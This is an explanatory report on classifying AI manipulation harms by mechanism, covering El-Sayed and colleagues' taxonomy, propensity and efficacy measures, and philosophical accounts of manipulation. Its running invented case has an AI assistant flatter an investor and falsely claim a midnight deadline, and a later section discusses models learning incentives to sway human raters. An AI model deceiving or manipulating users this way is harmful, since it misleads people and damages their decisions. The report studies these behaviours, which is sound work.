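# Classifying AI manipulation and persuasion harms by mechanism

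## What these schemes classify and the terms they use

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or speech on request, can change what people believe and do. Sometimes they do this by giving good reasons, but they can also flatter, frighten, mislead or rush the user. Researchers can classify the resulting harms by outcome (lost money, an illness, a changed vote) or by mechanism, meaning how the influence worked. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest classification by mechanism. Most of its twenty authors were at Google DeepMind, and several later tests and experiments build on this classification.

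An invented conversation shows what difference the sorting makes. A woman has $1,000 to invest and asks an AI assistant to help her choose between two funds. One tracks the 500 largest companies in the world and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other buys young robotics, AI and space companies and might gain or lose 25%. (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, made up both funds for an experiment in which participants divided imaginary money between them.)

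Somebody has set the assistant up to favour the risky fund. It starts by telling her, accurately, that she has other savings and won't need this money for fifteen years, so she can sit out some bad years. When she isn't convinced, it tells her that her questions show a feel for markets that most professionals lack. She says she would like to sleep on it, and it falsely claims that the fund closes to new investors at midnight. She invests the whole $1,000, and after a bad year she has $750 left.

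Someone sorting by outcome would record only the $250 loss. El-Sayed and colleagues' map of outcomes would place it under economic harm, which includes damage to a person's access to money or ability to build wealth. Sorting by mechanism means examining each part of the conversation separately. The facts about her savings are ordinary rational persuasion, so they would not be recorded. The compliment goes under building trust and rapport. The midnight deadline is a falsehood that also puts her under pressure.

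The two lists differ even more if the ending changes. If the fund has a good year and she makes $250, the outcome entry disappears, but the compliment and the deadline remain on the other list. If the assistant gives her only the facts, and she invests anyway and loses money, there is a loss but no manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues think the investor who made money was still harmed. They call this process harm, to distinguish it from the outcome harm of losing the money.

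### The family tree of influence

The widest term is influence. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it in a way they describe as standard:

- Influence: any way of shaping what another person believes, wants or does
  - Coercion: influence through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm
  - Exploitation: influence by taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances
  - Persuasion: influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist
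    - Rational persuasion: persuasion by reason, evidence and argument
    - Manipulation: persuasion that exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide, and the errors these lead to) or misrepresents information
      - Deception: manipulation that plants a false belief

Influence counts as persuasion rather than coercion here if the person could have said no. The woman could have closed her laptop at any point, so everything the assistant did counts as persuasion, including giving her facts. El-Sayed and colleagues exclude exploitation and physical coercion from their study, reasoning that in 2024 an AI system's capacity for either was largely hypothetical, whereas researchers had already documented AI persuasion.

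El-Sayed and colleagues arrange their categories as a tree, but some of the branches overlap. Their example of exploitation is an AI that uses someone's weak command of a language to manipulate them, which fits under both exploitation and manipulation. Threats are also hard to place. El-Sayed and colleagues classify them as manipulation and give the example of a system that ends the conversation unless the user complies. But they also write that coercion works openly and manipulation covertly, and a threat is a very open form of influence. One could defend the classification on grounds of resistibility, since most people can ignore a chatbot that threatens to stop chatting. That may be less true for someone who relies heavily on a companion chatbot.

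Some writers use "persuasion" for every kind of influence, including force, while others use it only for rational argument. El-Sayed and colleagues define it more broadly than rational argument but more narrowly than all influence, so they use "persuasive" as a neutral description of a model. That suits conversations like the invented one, where good arguments and bad tricks appear within a few minutes.

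*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes a different division, one that had long prevailed in bioethics. It puts rational persuasion at one end and coercion at the other, and calls everything in between manipulation. It has no separate category for exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* asks whether everything in the middle really counts as manipulation, and rival definitions of the term give different answers.

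The schemes differ most on where they place deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) puts it under manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues do, because manipulation need not create a false belief. For example, after hearing the compliment, the woman may believe nothing false about the fund and simply like the assistant more. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, instead treats deception as one of the concepts that define manipulation's boundaries, alongside rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists rational persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation as five modes of influence, but allows that deception might be a kind of manipulation, or manipulation a kind of deception. The choice determines whether a tally counts the midnight deadline under manipulation or separately. The rest of this report treats deception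 as a form of manipulation.

The tree doesn't include nudging. A nudge, as Schmidt and Engelen (2020) describe it in *The ethics of nudging*, changes the presentation of the options but not the options themselves, without paying or forcing anybody. The assistant would have been nudging if it had only listed the technology fund first or made it the default choice. Akbulut and colleagues call nudging related to manipulation but distinct from it. El-Sayed and colleagues include defaults and similar devices in their list of routes to persuasion, but they add that only some ways of arranging a choice are manipulative, for instance when the arrangement exploits a bias to hide the most relevant information. That caveat seems necessary, because an assistant can't describe two funds without putting one of them first.

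### Mechanism, model feature and cue

"Mechanism" is the central term in these schemes, and El-Sayed and colleagues use it in two senses. They first define mechanisms as the psychological processes that explain why a person thinks or acts in some way. When they present their list, they instead use the word for the functions and attributes that enable a model to persuade. The list mixes the two senses, including both trust, which is a state of the user, and personalisation, which is something the system does. In one passage they also call gaslighting (undermining someone's sense of reality) a mechanism, although their own table places it one level below mechanisms.

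This distinction affects measurement. Researchers can inspect a function of the model before anyone has used it, but they need an experiment with people to find a process inside a person's head, because it doesn't show in a transcript.

Here, a *mechanism* is a general route by which a message influences someone, such as building trust or altering how choices look. A *model feature* is a property or behaviour of the AI system that makes that route available, such as memory of earlier conversations or a habit of praising the user. A *manipulative cue* is an instance of a manipulative technique that an observer can point to in a particular response. In the investment conversation, the mechanism is trust, the model feature is the habit of praising the user, and the cue is the sentence complimenting her feel for markets.

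Published lists of cues and features differ in what they include. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery in their table but not false urgency, though a made-up deadline would presumably fit under their broader heading of deception. Akbulut and colleagues drew on that earlier work and, after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, chose eight cues to count, including false urgency but not flattery. A reader who applied only one of the lists to the investment conversation would therefore find either flattery or false urgency by name, but not both.

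Two measurements use these terms. *Propensity* is how often a model produces manipulative cues under stated conditions. *Efficacy* is how much an interaction changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline.

Akbulut and colleagues calculate overall propensity as the share of a model's responses that contain at least one cue. The assistant made three attempts to sway the woman. One of them uses a cue on their list of eight, so the propensity is 33%. If the list also included flattery, the same conversation would score 67%. This makes percentages from different schemes hard to compare.

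Measuring efficacy requires many people and a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants who chatted with a model with others who read a set of static cards slanted towards one of the options. They call the result "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because the measure includes any change of mind, even one brought about by good arguments. In the invented case, she moved her money after hearing the facts, the compliment and the deadline, and nobody can tell from one conversation which of them persuaded her.

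### How the 2024 scheme came about

El-Sayed and colleagues built their list from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics, and from an extensive literature review covering psychology, behavioural science, political science and research on how people interact with computers and robots. They kept only mechanisms with a clear link to persuasion in the existing literature. The resulting list has six mechanisms, with 37 model features divided among them. They present it as a starting point because they considered an exhaustive list infeasible, given the many candidate mechanisms and how little research exists on them.

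A technique is on the list because researchers have connected it with persuasion in some setting, often between two people or between a person and a much older machine. The evidence on flattery, for example, includes a 1997 study of computers that praised their users. El-Sayed and colleagues did not run their own experiment, so the list does not show which techniques change people's minds when a chatbot uses them.

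The scheme is limited to text because language models are widely available and people do most of their persuading in words, but its table is slightly broader. Five of the features, including gaze and social touch, matter only for a system with a body or an avatar, and a sixth, prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech), needs a voice.

Within text, they cover AI systems that talk to a person directly and AI systems that write something one human can use word for word on another. A broker's request for a ready-to-send message with a false closing date would therefore be in scope. General information about persuasion, such as why deadlines work on buyers, is out of scope, and so is advice on becoming more persuasive. Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post, are in scope only when somebody combines them with a generative model. Akbulut and colleagues set a narrower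 scope for their experiments, testing only manipulation by the model itself and not its use as a tool for other people's campaigns.

Why treat generative AI separately, when people have studied propaganda and salesmanship for so long? El-Sayed and colleagues argue that it has a new risk profile, and give three reasons:

- The exchange goes both ways, so a system can adjust a manipulative strategy to what the user has just written. The assistant reached for the deadline only after the woman asked for time.
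- Conversations can run long, and models can now take a great deal of earlier text into account. Influence can then proceed in small steps, some of them too small to notice.
- Humans review very little of the vast number of conversations that take place, and the authors conclude from this that governance should be precautionary.

None of these is new on its own. A decent car salesman adjusts to his customer from one sentence to the next, and a confidence trickster may work on a single victim for months. Advertising reaches millions, though journalists and regulators can read most of its messages. People haven't had to deal before with a salesman's attentiveness at an advertiser's scale, in conversations that hardly anyone else sees. This argument is about what the technology makes possible, and El-Sayed and colleagues do not measure how much stronger the influence becomes as a result.

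The shortage of review may also be the easiest of the three to reduce. Chats leave transcripts, unlike sales conversations on a car lot, and software can search more transcripts than any team of people could read. In the public policy part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model go through the conversations and mark the cues.

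## Telling rational persuasion from manipulation

A person or program that marks manipulative cues in a transcript needs a rule for what counts as manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their proposals into three rough families, which define manipulation as getting around the target's reason, tricking the target, or applying pressure that stops short of coercion. Some writers combine these, and a few think no definition will ever work. The rival accounts disagree even about whether something as ordinary as a guilt trip is manipulation.

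### Four accounts and a sceptic

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to "covertly influence another person's decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides, such as a common bias or a bad mood. The influence is covert only if the target doesn't know about it and couldn't easily find out by asking herself what was moving her. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, points out that on this view the influence also has to stay hidden, so if the target sees through it, the attempt to manipulate her has failed.

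Treating manipulation as hidden influence distinguishes it from both persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. Klenk rejects this view, but he explains why, without it, no cases seem to be left to call manipulation. If the target can see the influence clearly and goes along willingly, it's hard to say what was wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

Blumenthal-Barby would rather drop the word "manipulation" because she thinks its usual sense in bioethics covers far too much, including a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a man who flatters his partner to cheer her up after a hard day. She replaces it with two kinds of "nonargumentative influence". Reason-bypassing influence, such as framing, defaults and subconscious cues, works without engaging the person's reasoning, and often without the person noticing. Reason-countering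 influence sets a feeling, a desire or social pressure against what the person has reasoned out, and the person usually notices. She puts argument, omission, and force or severe threats in three separate categories.

The same technique can either bypass a person's reason or counter it. If someone hears that 86% of people wear seat belts and buckles up without thinking about it, a social norm has bypassed his reason. If his boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers and he feels he had better get the shot, a social norm has countered it. Blumenthal-Barby judges separately whether the influence was acceptable. She asks, among other things, whether anyone blocked the person's options, whether he knew about the influence and how it worked, and what he could reasonably expect from someone in that relationship to him. El-Sayed and colleagues adopted her two categories but classified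 both as manipulation, a term she had wanted to drop because it is morally loaded.

The Stanford entry considers three ways to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read literally, "bypass" covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (as people imagine them to work) but leaves out nagging and guilt trips. Read loosely, to mean any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for a job interview, which tells the interviewer very little about what the candidate is like on other days. The third way is to count some emotional appeals as part of good reasoning, but deciding which ones is more or less the original problem of telling persuasion from manipulation.

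Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford entry, proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of such a standard, so lying to her and trying to make her panic needlessly both count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one centred on the influencer, who has to be acting intentionally. Philosophers who hold such accounts disagree about whether the influencer must regard the belief or feeling as faulty, as Noggle held in 1996, or whether it must actually be faulty.

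An account that explains manipulation as trickery has trouble with nagging, because the target may have all her facts right. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds a second kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia). A parent makes this mistake when she buys a phone to stop her child's nagging even though she thinks she shouldn't. Philosophers have not settled whether all manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

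Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. As the Stanford entry summarises it, the manipulator uses some method on a person while disregarding whether it reveals any reason for her to do what he wants. He needn't hide anything or want her to believe anything false. On a strict reading, a salesman who will make whichever claim closes the deal, true or false, manipulates even the customers who hear a true one. The same would apply to the assistant in the investment conversation, since somebody had set it up to push the risky fund regardless. Even its accurate remarks about the woman's savings might then count as manipulation, which is a problem for anyone who wants to classify a conversation sentence by sentence.

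Cass Sunstein, who co-invented the term "nudge", doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. His 2025 book proposes a legal right against manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. According to the Stanford entry, he applies the idea to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge" (making something needlessly difficult so that people give up on it). An approach like this can't classify a case in isolation. Whether a guilt trip counts as manipulation would depend partly on whether the law should regulate it, and within a family it presumably shouldn't.

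### The accounts on the same five cases

Most of the verdicts in this table are applications of the four definitions, which their authors did not make themselves.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing or countering reason | Faulty mental state | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open guilt trip | Not manipulation | Counters reason | Manipulation if the guilt is excessive | Manipulation in most versions |
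| A coach who mixes health evidence with body shaming | Neither part, unless he disguises the shaming | Evidence is argument; shaming counters reason | Shaming is manipulation if the shame is unwarranted | Shaming is manipulation |
| Survival rate quoted instead of mortality rate | Manipulation if deliberate | Bypasses reason | Unclear | Depends on why the speaker chose it |
| A true argument in jargon the listener can't follow | Manipulation if the speaker counts on his not realising | Bypasses reason in effect | Unclear, since the belief is true | Manipulation, unless the speaker expected him to follow |
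| A fact-dense argument with false facts in it | Manipulation if the speaker knows | No obvious place | Manipulation if the speaker knows | Manipulation if the speaker didn't care |

Klenk takes one of his counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend together he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Nothing here is hidden from Janice, so on the hidden-influence account Mike hasn't manipulated her. A defender of that account could accept this and say that Janice acted on a poor reason if she could have resisted, and that her father coerced her if she couldn't. Both descriptions seem strained, because she had a choice, and saying she acted on a poor reason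 leaves out that he spent a weekend pressuring her.

In Barnhill's story, Mike also thinks Janice *ought* to feel extremely guilty. If manipulation means inducing a feeling that the manipulator himself considers unsuitable, Mike did not manipulate her, however miserable he made her. By an objective standard, he manipulated her if her guilt was out of proportion. Klenk needs the case to count as manipulation, and it probably does. One could defend Mike's first remark, because her parents' distress is a real consideration that she might not have thought of, but by the tenth repetition he is telling her nothing new.

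El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence for exercising more and also shames him about his body. The evidence is unobjectionable on every account, though on Klenk's only if the coach cares whether it gives this client a reason to exercise. The accounts differ on the shaming much as they do on the guilt trip, because the client can hardly miss it. A cleverer coach might disguise an insult as a medical observation, which would make the influence hidden as well.

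None of the accounts includes a rule for judging an interaction that mixes rational persuasion with manipulation. They therefore don't settle whether the coach manipulated the client into joining the gym if the evidence alone would have persuaded him. El-Sayed and colleagues allow a single interaction to contain both rational and manipulative persuasion, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

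A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die of it. The figures are equivalent, yet some evidence suggests that patients choose surgery more often when they hear the survival rate. If the surgeon quotes the survival rate for that reason, she is exploiting a known bias without the patient noticing, which is close to a textbook case of hidden influence. Blumenthal-Barby classes framing as reason-bypassing and uses further questions to decide whether it is acceptable. The faulty-state account is harder to apply, since the patient believes something true and important, and only his level of fear could be faulty. If the surgeon thinks he is too frightened and quotes the survival rate to reduce his fear to a sensible level, she is moving him towards the ideal.

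One defence of the surgeon is that she has to start with one figure or the other, even if she gives both. The Stanford entry answers this with a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The analogy seems right. It also means that two surgeons can say the same sentence when only one of them is manipulating her patient, so nobody could tell from a transcript which one it was.

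Suppose every step of an argument is true and the reasoning is sound, but the listener can't follow the terminology and agrees because it sounds expert. El-Sayed and colleagues say in a note that this isn't rational persuasion and veers towards disguised manipulation. Klenk's account explains this best, because the speaker's method reveals no reason to this listener. If the speaker honestly thought the listener was following, it was only bad communication. On the hidden-influence account, much depends on whether the listener realises he is deferring. Someone who says "I didn't understand that, but you're the doctor" knows why he agreed. The faulty-state account is again hard to apply to a true belief, unless the fault lies in the listener's grounds for holding it.

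The opposite case is an argument that anyone can follow, full of specific figures, some of which are false. Experiments on fact-dense persuasion make this a practical worry. If the speaker knows the figures are false, this is deception, and three of the four accounts easily classify it as manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby's categories have no obvious place for it, because the listener's reasoning is fully engaged but relies on false information. If the speaker believes the figures, he has made an honest mistake under the hidden-influence and faulty-state accounts. Under Klenk's account, it is still manipulation if he didn't care whether the figures were good reasons.

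Klenk's account handles these five cases best, at least if manipulation can be done openly. But the account depends on the speaker's attitude, which is the hardest thing to establish about a language model. A model that makes up a statistic hasn't clearly lied or made an honest mistake, because it may not believe anything.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, list the level and type of intention that manipulation requires as a preliminary question for anyone who studies it online. The question is pressing for software. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests many versions of a website's content, layout and notifications and keeps whichever ones make people buy more. It could end up with a design that we'd call manipulative if a person had chosen it on purpose. Since nobody did, it is unclear whether anything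 manipulated the customers.

Philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm without intentions can manipulate people. Some say manipulation doesn't require intention, while others say it does and conclude that the algorithm manipulates nobody. Some writers say that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or exert something "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account, a machine can genuinely manipulate people if it operates without regard for their reasons. Another view traces the fault to the designer, who may not have wanted a manipulative product but took too little care to avoid making one. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* takes a related approach, focusing on influence that isn't accidental.

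Even among humans, some examples count against requiring strict intent for manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, yet it seems fair to call her manipulative. Small children can also be manipulative, though they could hardly form the elaborate intentions that some theories require.

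These examples show that a manipulator needn't intend *to manipulate*. But Joan wants attention, even if she wouldn't admit it, and the child wants the biscuit, so the examples don't show whether software could manipulate if it wants nothing at all.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and two colleagues tried to make the philosophical questions testable on AI systems. They described four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation differ. They were interested in systems that learn to manipulate without any designer intending it.

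Informally, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues make this exact with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant features of its environment, and the utility that training pushes it to increase. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a feature X if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through X, to its utility, so that changing X is one way to increase that utility.

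Their worked example is a feed that chooses posts for a user. At step 1 the user is in some state s₁ (her mood and tastes, say). The system shows her posts a₁ and collects a reward r₁, such as a click. The posts also affect her state at the next step, s₂, and that affects the next reward, r₂. If the designers train the system to maximise the sum of all rewards, the diagram contains the path

a₁ → s₂ → r₂

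and the system has an incentive to turn her into someone who clicks more. If they train it to maximise only r₁, the path through s₂ no longer leads to anything it is after, and this incentive disappears. It might still learn to show clickbait, which pays off within a single step.

Nobody had applied these diagrams to language models when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, but one can sketch how it would work. Developers often train models on human ratings, so a path runs from the reply, through the rater's impression of it, to the score. This gives the model an incentive to influence the rater's impression, whether by being right or by sounding authoritative when it is wrong, and the path is the same in both cases. The diagram can therefore reveal an incentive to influence people without showing whether the influence would be manipulative. For example, a program that orders maths exercises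 to help pupils learn also has a path through the pupils' beliefs, and it could not teach them without one.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, because training may be too short, or the model too weak, for it to learn that manipulation is rewarded. A model can also learn manipulative language without such an incentive, by imitating novels and web pages that contain it. Carroll and colleagues still expect that much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice will come from training incentives, which designers can change.

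Intent, the second axis, is meant to separate a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that manipulates by chance. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition makes no claim about machine minds or moral status and does not excuse designers. Under one proposal they review, by Henry Ashton, to intend a result a system must have had alternatives, be able to observe when the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it.

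This is hard to apply to the false midnight deadline in the investment conversation. The assistant had alternatives, and it could observe the result when the woman told it that she had invested. But whether it foresaw that result, and whether the result was good for it, depends on what the model represents about the world and what it is trying to achieve, and both are hard to determine. It might be better to test the model's behaviour by changing the situation so that deadlines drive users away. If the model then switches to whatever works, that suggests planning, but if it keeps inventing deadlines, it was probably repeating a line it had learned from salesmen.

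The main objection to requiring intent is that it is hard to measure. Researchers have no agreed test for it and no agreed threshold for how much planning would be enough, so a rule that depended on intent would be hard to apply to the systems it was written for. There is also a good objection to leaving intent out. A system that is still learning tries actions at random, and one of them may happen to be covert, harmful and favoured by its training objective. If the system never repeats that action, "manipulation" seems too strong a word for it.

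Carroll and colleagues define the third axis, covertness, as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. They think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. The same reasoning classified Janice's father as a coercer, and it's no more convincing here. Klenk gives another example from the literature, in which a man tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she'll lose a promotion. He is open about his aim, and he succeeds. She faces nothing like a threat, but he has surely manipulated her.

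A second objection is that, for AI, the covertness requirement may be too broad. It leaves out open guilt trips, but if covertness means that the person doesn't understand what is influencing her, it covers nearly every conversation with a chatbot, even one that only gives a weather forecast. Users don't know how developers trained the model or why it produced one phrase rather than another, and often the developers don't know either. Carroll and colleagues admit that they can't say in general which kind of ignorance should count. Asking users is also unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works and people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether something influenced them.

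Harm is the fourth axis. One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this, a researcher has to describe who that person would otherwise have become, which is hard because people change all the time without anyone manipulating them. For a recommender system, the comparison could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and Carroll and colleagues see no neutral way to choose. Their paper ends without a definition, and they recommend precautions in the meantime.

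### The two 2024 definitions, clause by clause

El-Sayed and colleagues knew these debates well. Susser is a co-author, and they acknowledge Klenk's case against covertness in a footnote. They begin their discussion of manipulation with a formula of Susser's in which the manipulator influences someone "intentionally and covertly", but the definitions they adopted include neither word.

Both definitions cover outputs that are "likely to convince" the users who receive them to take up, strengthen or alter a belief, a preference or a way of behaving. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative outputs do it by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", and the definition also requires that they do so "in ways likely to subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity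 of the person's decision-making.

The words "likely to" replace the requirements of intent and success. Nobody has to be trying to convince the user, as long as the output would probably do so. An output can also be manipulative before anybody has read it, whereas Susser and colleagues required the manipulator to succeed. A lie too clumsy to convince anyone fails the definition's first clause. The definition drops the requirement that manipulation be covert, so an open guilt trip can qualify if it exploits a bias and is likely to make the person decide worse.

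The second clause doesn't cover every case. A sincere but weak argument offers no sound reasons and needn't exploit a bias or misrepresent anything, so it is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation. The fitness coach's speech is both rational persuasion and manipulation. The argument in impenetrable jargon does contain relevant facts and sound reasons, which is presumably why El-Sayed and colleagues needed to exclude it with a note that rational persuasion takes the audience into account. Without the note, a rater could count any true argument as rational persuasion, even if the user had no chance of understanding it.

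These definitions make the question practical. A rater can judge an output from its text, without looking inside the model or asking what its developers wanted. That makes it possible to check thousands of replies, and it spares the rater an argument about machine minds. The two surgeons who spoke the same sentence to the same sort of patient would get the same verdict, which is unfair to one of them but probably right for a rule about outputs. (A court may still want to know who meant what.)

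A rater can't always classify a reply from its text alone. To tell whether "the fund closes at midnight" is false, for example, the rater needs the fund's terms. The word "likely" in the definition's first and third clauses requires the rater to predict the effect on readers. A rater who has never seen how people respond to a guilt appeal can only guess, which the definition allows. The definition also puts a statistic that a model garbled by accident in the same class as one that somebody instructed it to invent, if both are likely to mislead. That may be fine for deciding whether to block the reply, but it would be a poor basis for assigning blame.

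The larger problem concerns emotions and heuristics, because people also use both to reason well. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves cite work arguing that emotional considerations can be part of a rational decision, as well as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that, under uncertainty, simple rules built on experience often beat lengthy analysis. Someone who feels afraid on hearing that a lump may be cancer isn't thinking less clearly than someone who feels no fear. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of smokers' lungs, but many people wouldn't call the pictures manipulative.

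So a message that uses a heuristic or stirs a strong feeling isn't necessarily manipulative. Suppose the woman with $1,000 asks a second assistant about the midnight deadline, and it replies, "Never trust an investment that you have to make tonight." This is excellent advice, even though it is a crude rule of thumb, plays on her fear of being cheated, and gives no evidence about this particular fund. Whether it "exploits" a heuristic or merely uses one depends on the third clause, whether it is likely to make her decide worse. To judge that, a rater needs some idea of what deciding well would have looked like for her.

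## Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*Outcome harm*, such as the investor's $250 loss, comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. *Process harm* comes from the manipulative part of the influence, even if the decision turns out well. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, the thing harmed is the person's autonomy or "cognitive integrity" (roughly, her control over her own thinking). Their table combines the two kinds of harm with the two kinds of persuasion:

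| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Process harm | No | Yes, to autonomy or cognitive integrity |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and he develops an eating disorder. The outcome harms him, although the system did nothing underhand. Good reasons can also persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who, unknown to the cook, is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can cause harm through both the process and the outcome, as when a system manipulates someone into believing he has no friends and he then hurts himself.

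Advice to track calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and cause someone who is already underweight to lose more. El-Sayed and colleagues use this case to show how much outcome harm depends on context. A company can't tell whether such advice will be harmful without knowing who will read it. But if the system shames both users into counting calories, the process entry is "yes" for both.

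Few people would dispute that both kinds of persuasion can have harmful outcomes. The "yes" and the "no" in the top row are stronger claims, and philosophers have challenged both.

### From wrong to harm

El-Sayed and colleagues start from the common view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, even when something else outweighs it. It is wrong because it fails to respect the person's autonomy, and they infer from this that, on many accounts, some harm is inherent in the process. Akbulut and colleagues directly call manipulation "pro tanto harmful".

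The inference from disrespect to harm needs another premise, because people can wrong someone without harming her. If a man reads his flatmate's diary, puts it back and never uses what he learned, he has wronged her, but it's hard to name anything in her life that went worse. The missing premise is that manipulation leaves people less able to run their own lives. Susser and colleagues believe this, and they consider the damage to autonomy deeper than any economic loss. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by testing that autonomy was lost.

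The philosopher Sarah Buss makes a similar objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice, so he hasn't taken that choice away. One can reply that she still loses autonomy, because false beliefs and pressure make it harder for her to reach the goals she has chosen. The reply works well for the false midnight deadline in the investment conversation, since the woman wanted to sleep on her decision and the lie kept her from doing so. It works less well for the compliment about her feel for markets, which by itself didn't stop her from doing anything she had planned.

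Some philosophers also doubt that manipulation is always a pro tanto wrong. It may only be wrong *prima facie*, meaning that the presumption against it sometimes disappears. For example, misdirection in a game and a play that works on the audience's feelings don't seem even slightly wrong. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption can disappear and that, where it doesn't, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts many of the small manoeuvres that smooth over social awkwardness as manipulation. On any of these views, the "yes" in the table should be something like "usually" or "sometimes".

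Suppose the woman knows the fund's terms and doesn't believe the deadline, so the lie doesn't degrade her decision. The 2024 definition doesn't require manipulation to succeed, and Akbulut and colleagues would still count the cue. They argue that attempts can harm people regardless of their effect, though "wrong" seems more accurate than "harm". In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall defines persuasion as an activity that may or may not succeed, so the disrespect he describes can lie in the attempt itself. A tally of cues therefore records dangerous behaviour, most of which may hurt nobody.

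By contrast, if the compliment swayed the woman without her realising it, her decision rests partly on something she never had the chance to weigh. Her ignorance doesn't reduce the harm, and it removes her best opportunity to correct the decision.

Consent is harder to fit into the table. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people willingly sign up for persuasive techniques in coaching, weight management and learning new skills. For example, a runner might ask her training app to make her feel guilty whenever she skips a session. Marshall distinguishes considerations that remove disrespect from those that merely outweigh it. Good consequences might justify a lie, but the liar may still owe the victim an apology, and the victim has some reason to resent the lie. Fully informed, rational consent plausibly removes the disrespect, so the runner would have no reason to resent the app for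 making her feel guilty.

The table has no row for consent, but the 2024 definition may allow for it. If the runner asked for a guilt trip to help her keep her own resolution, it arguably doesn't degrade her decision-making and so isn't manipulation. But clicking "accept" on the terms of service doesn't meet Marshall's demanding standard, and her agreement to feel guilty about training doesn't extend to cancelling her subscription.

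The Stanford entry gives an example of manipulating someone for her own good without her consent. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It seems that he acted well on balance but should have used a more honest method if he had one. Massimo Renzo explains that the manipulation is still objectionable because, although Irving makes Tonya's happiness his aim, he imposes that aim on her and doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

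So manipulation for someone's benefit still counts as manipulation, but it's doubtful that Irving harmed Tonya. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions the argument that even beneficial manipulation often harms people by overriding their deliberation. One could also say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy for an afternoon but strengthened it for years. On either view the answer is still "yes", but process harm then becomes something a person can suffer while ending up better off in every other way. It would be clearer to call this a process *wrong* and to speak of harm only when the manipulation makes someone's decision worse. Otherwise a company might weigh a thousand compliments that failed to influence anyone against one eating disorder, as if they were amounts of the same thing.

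### Accurate arguments that leave something out

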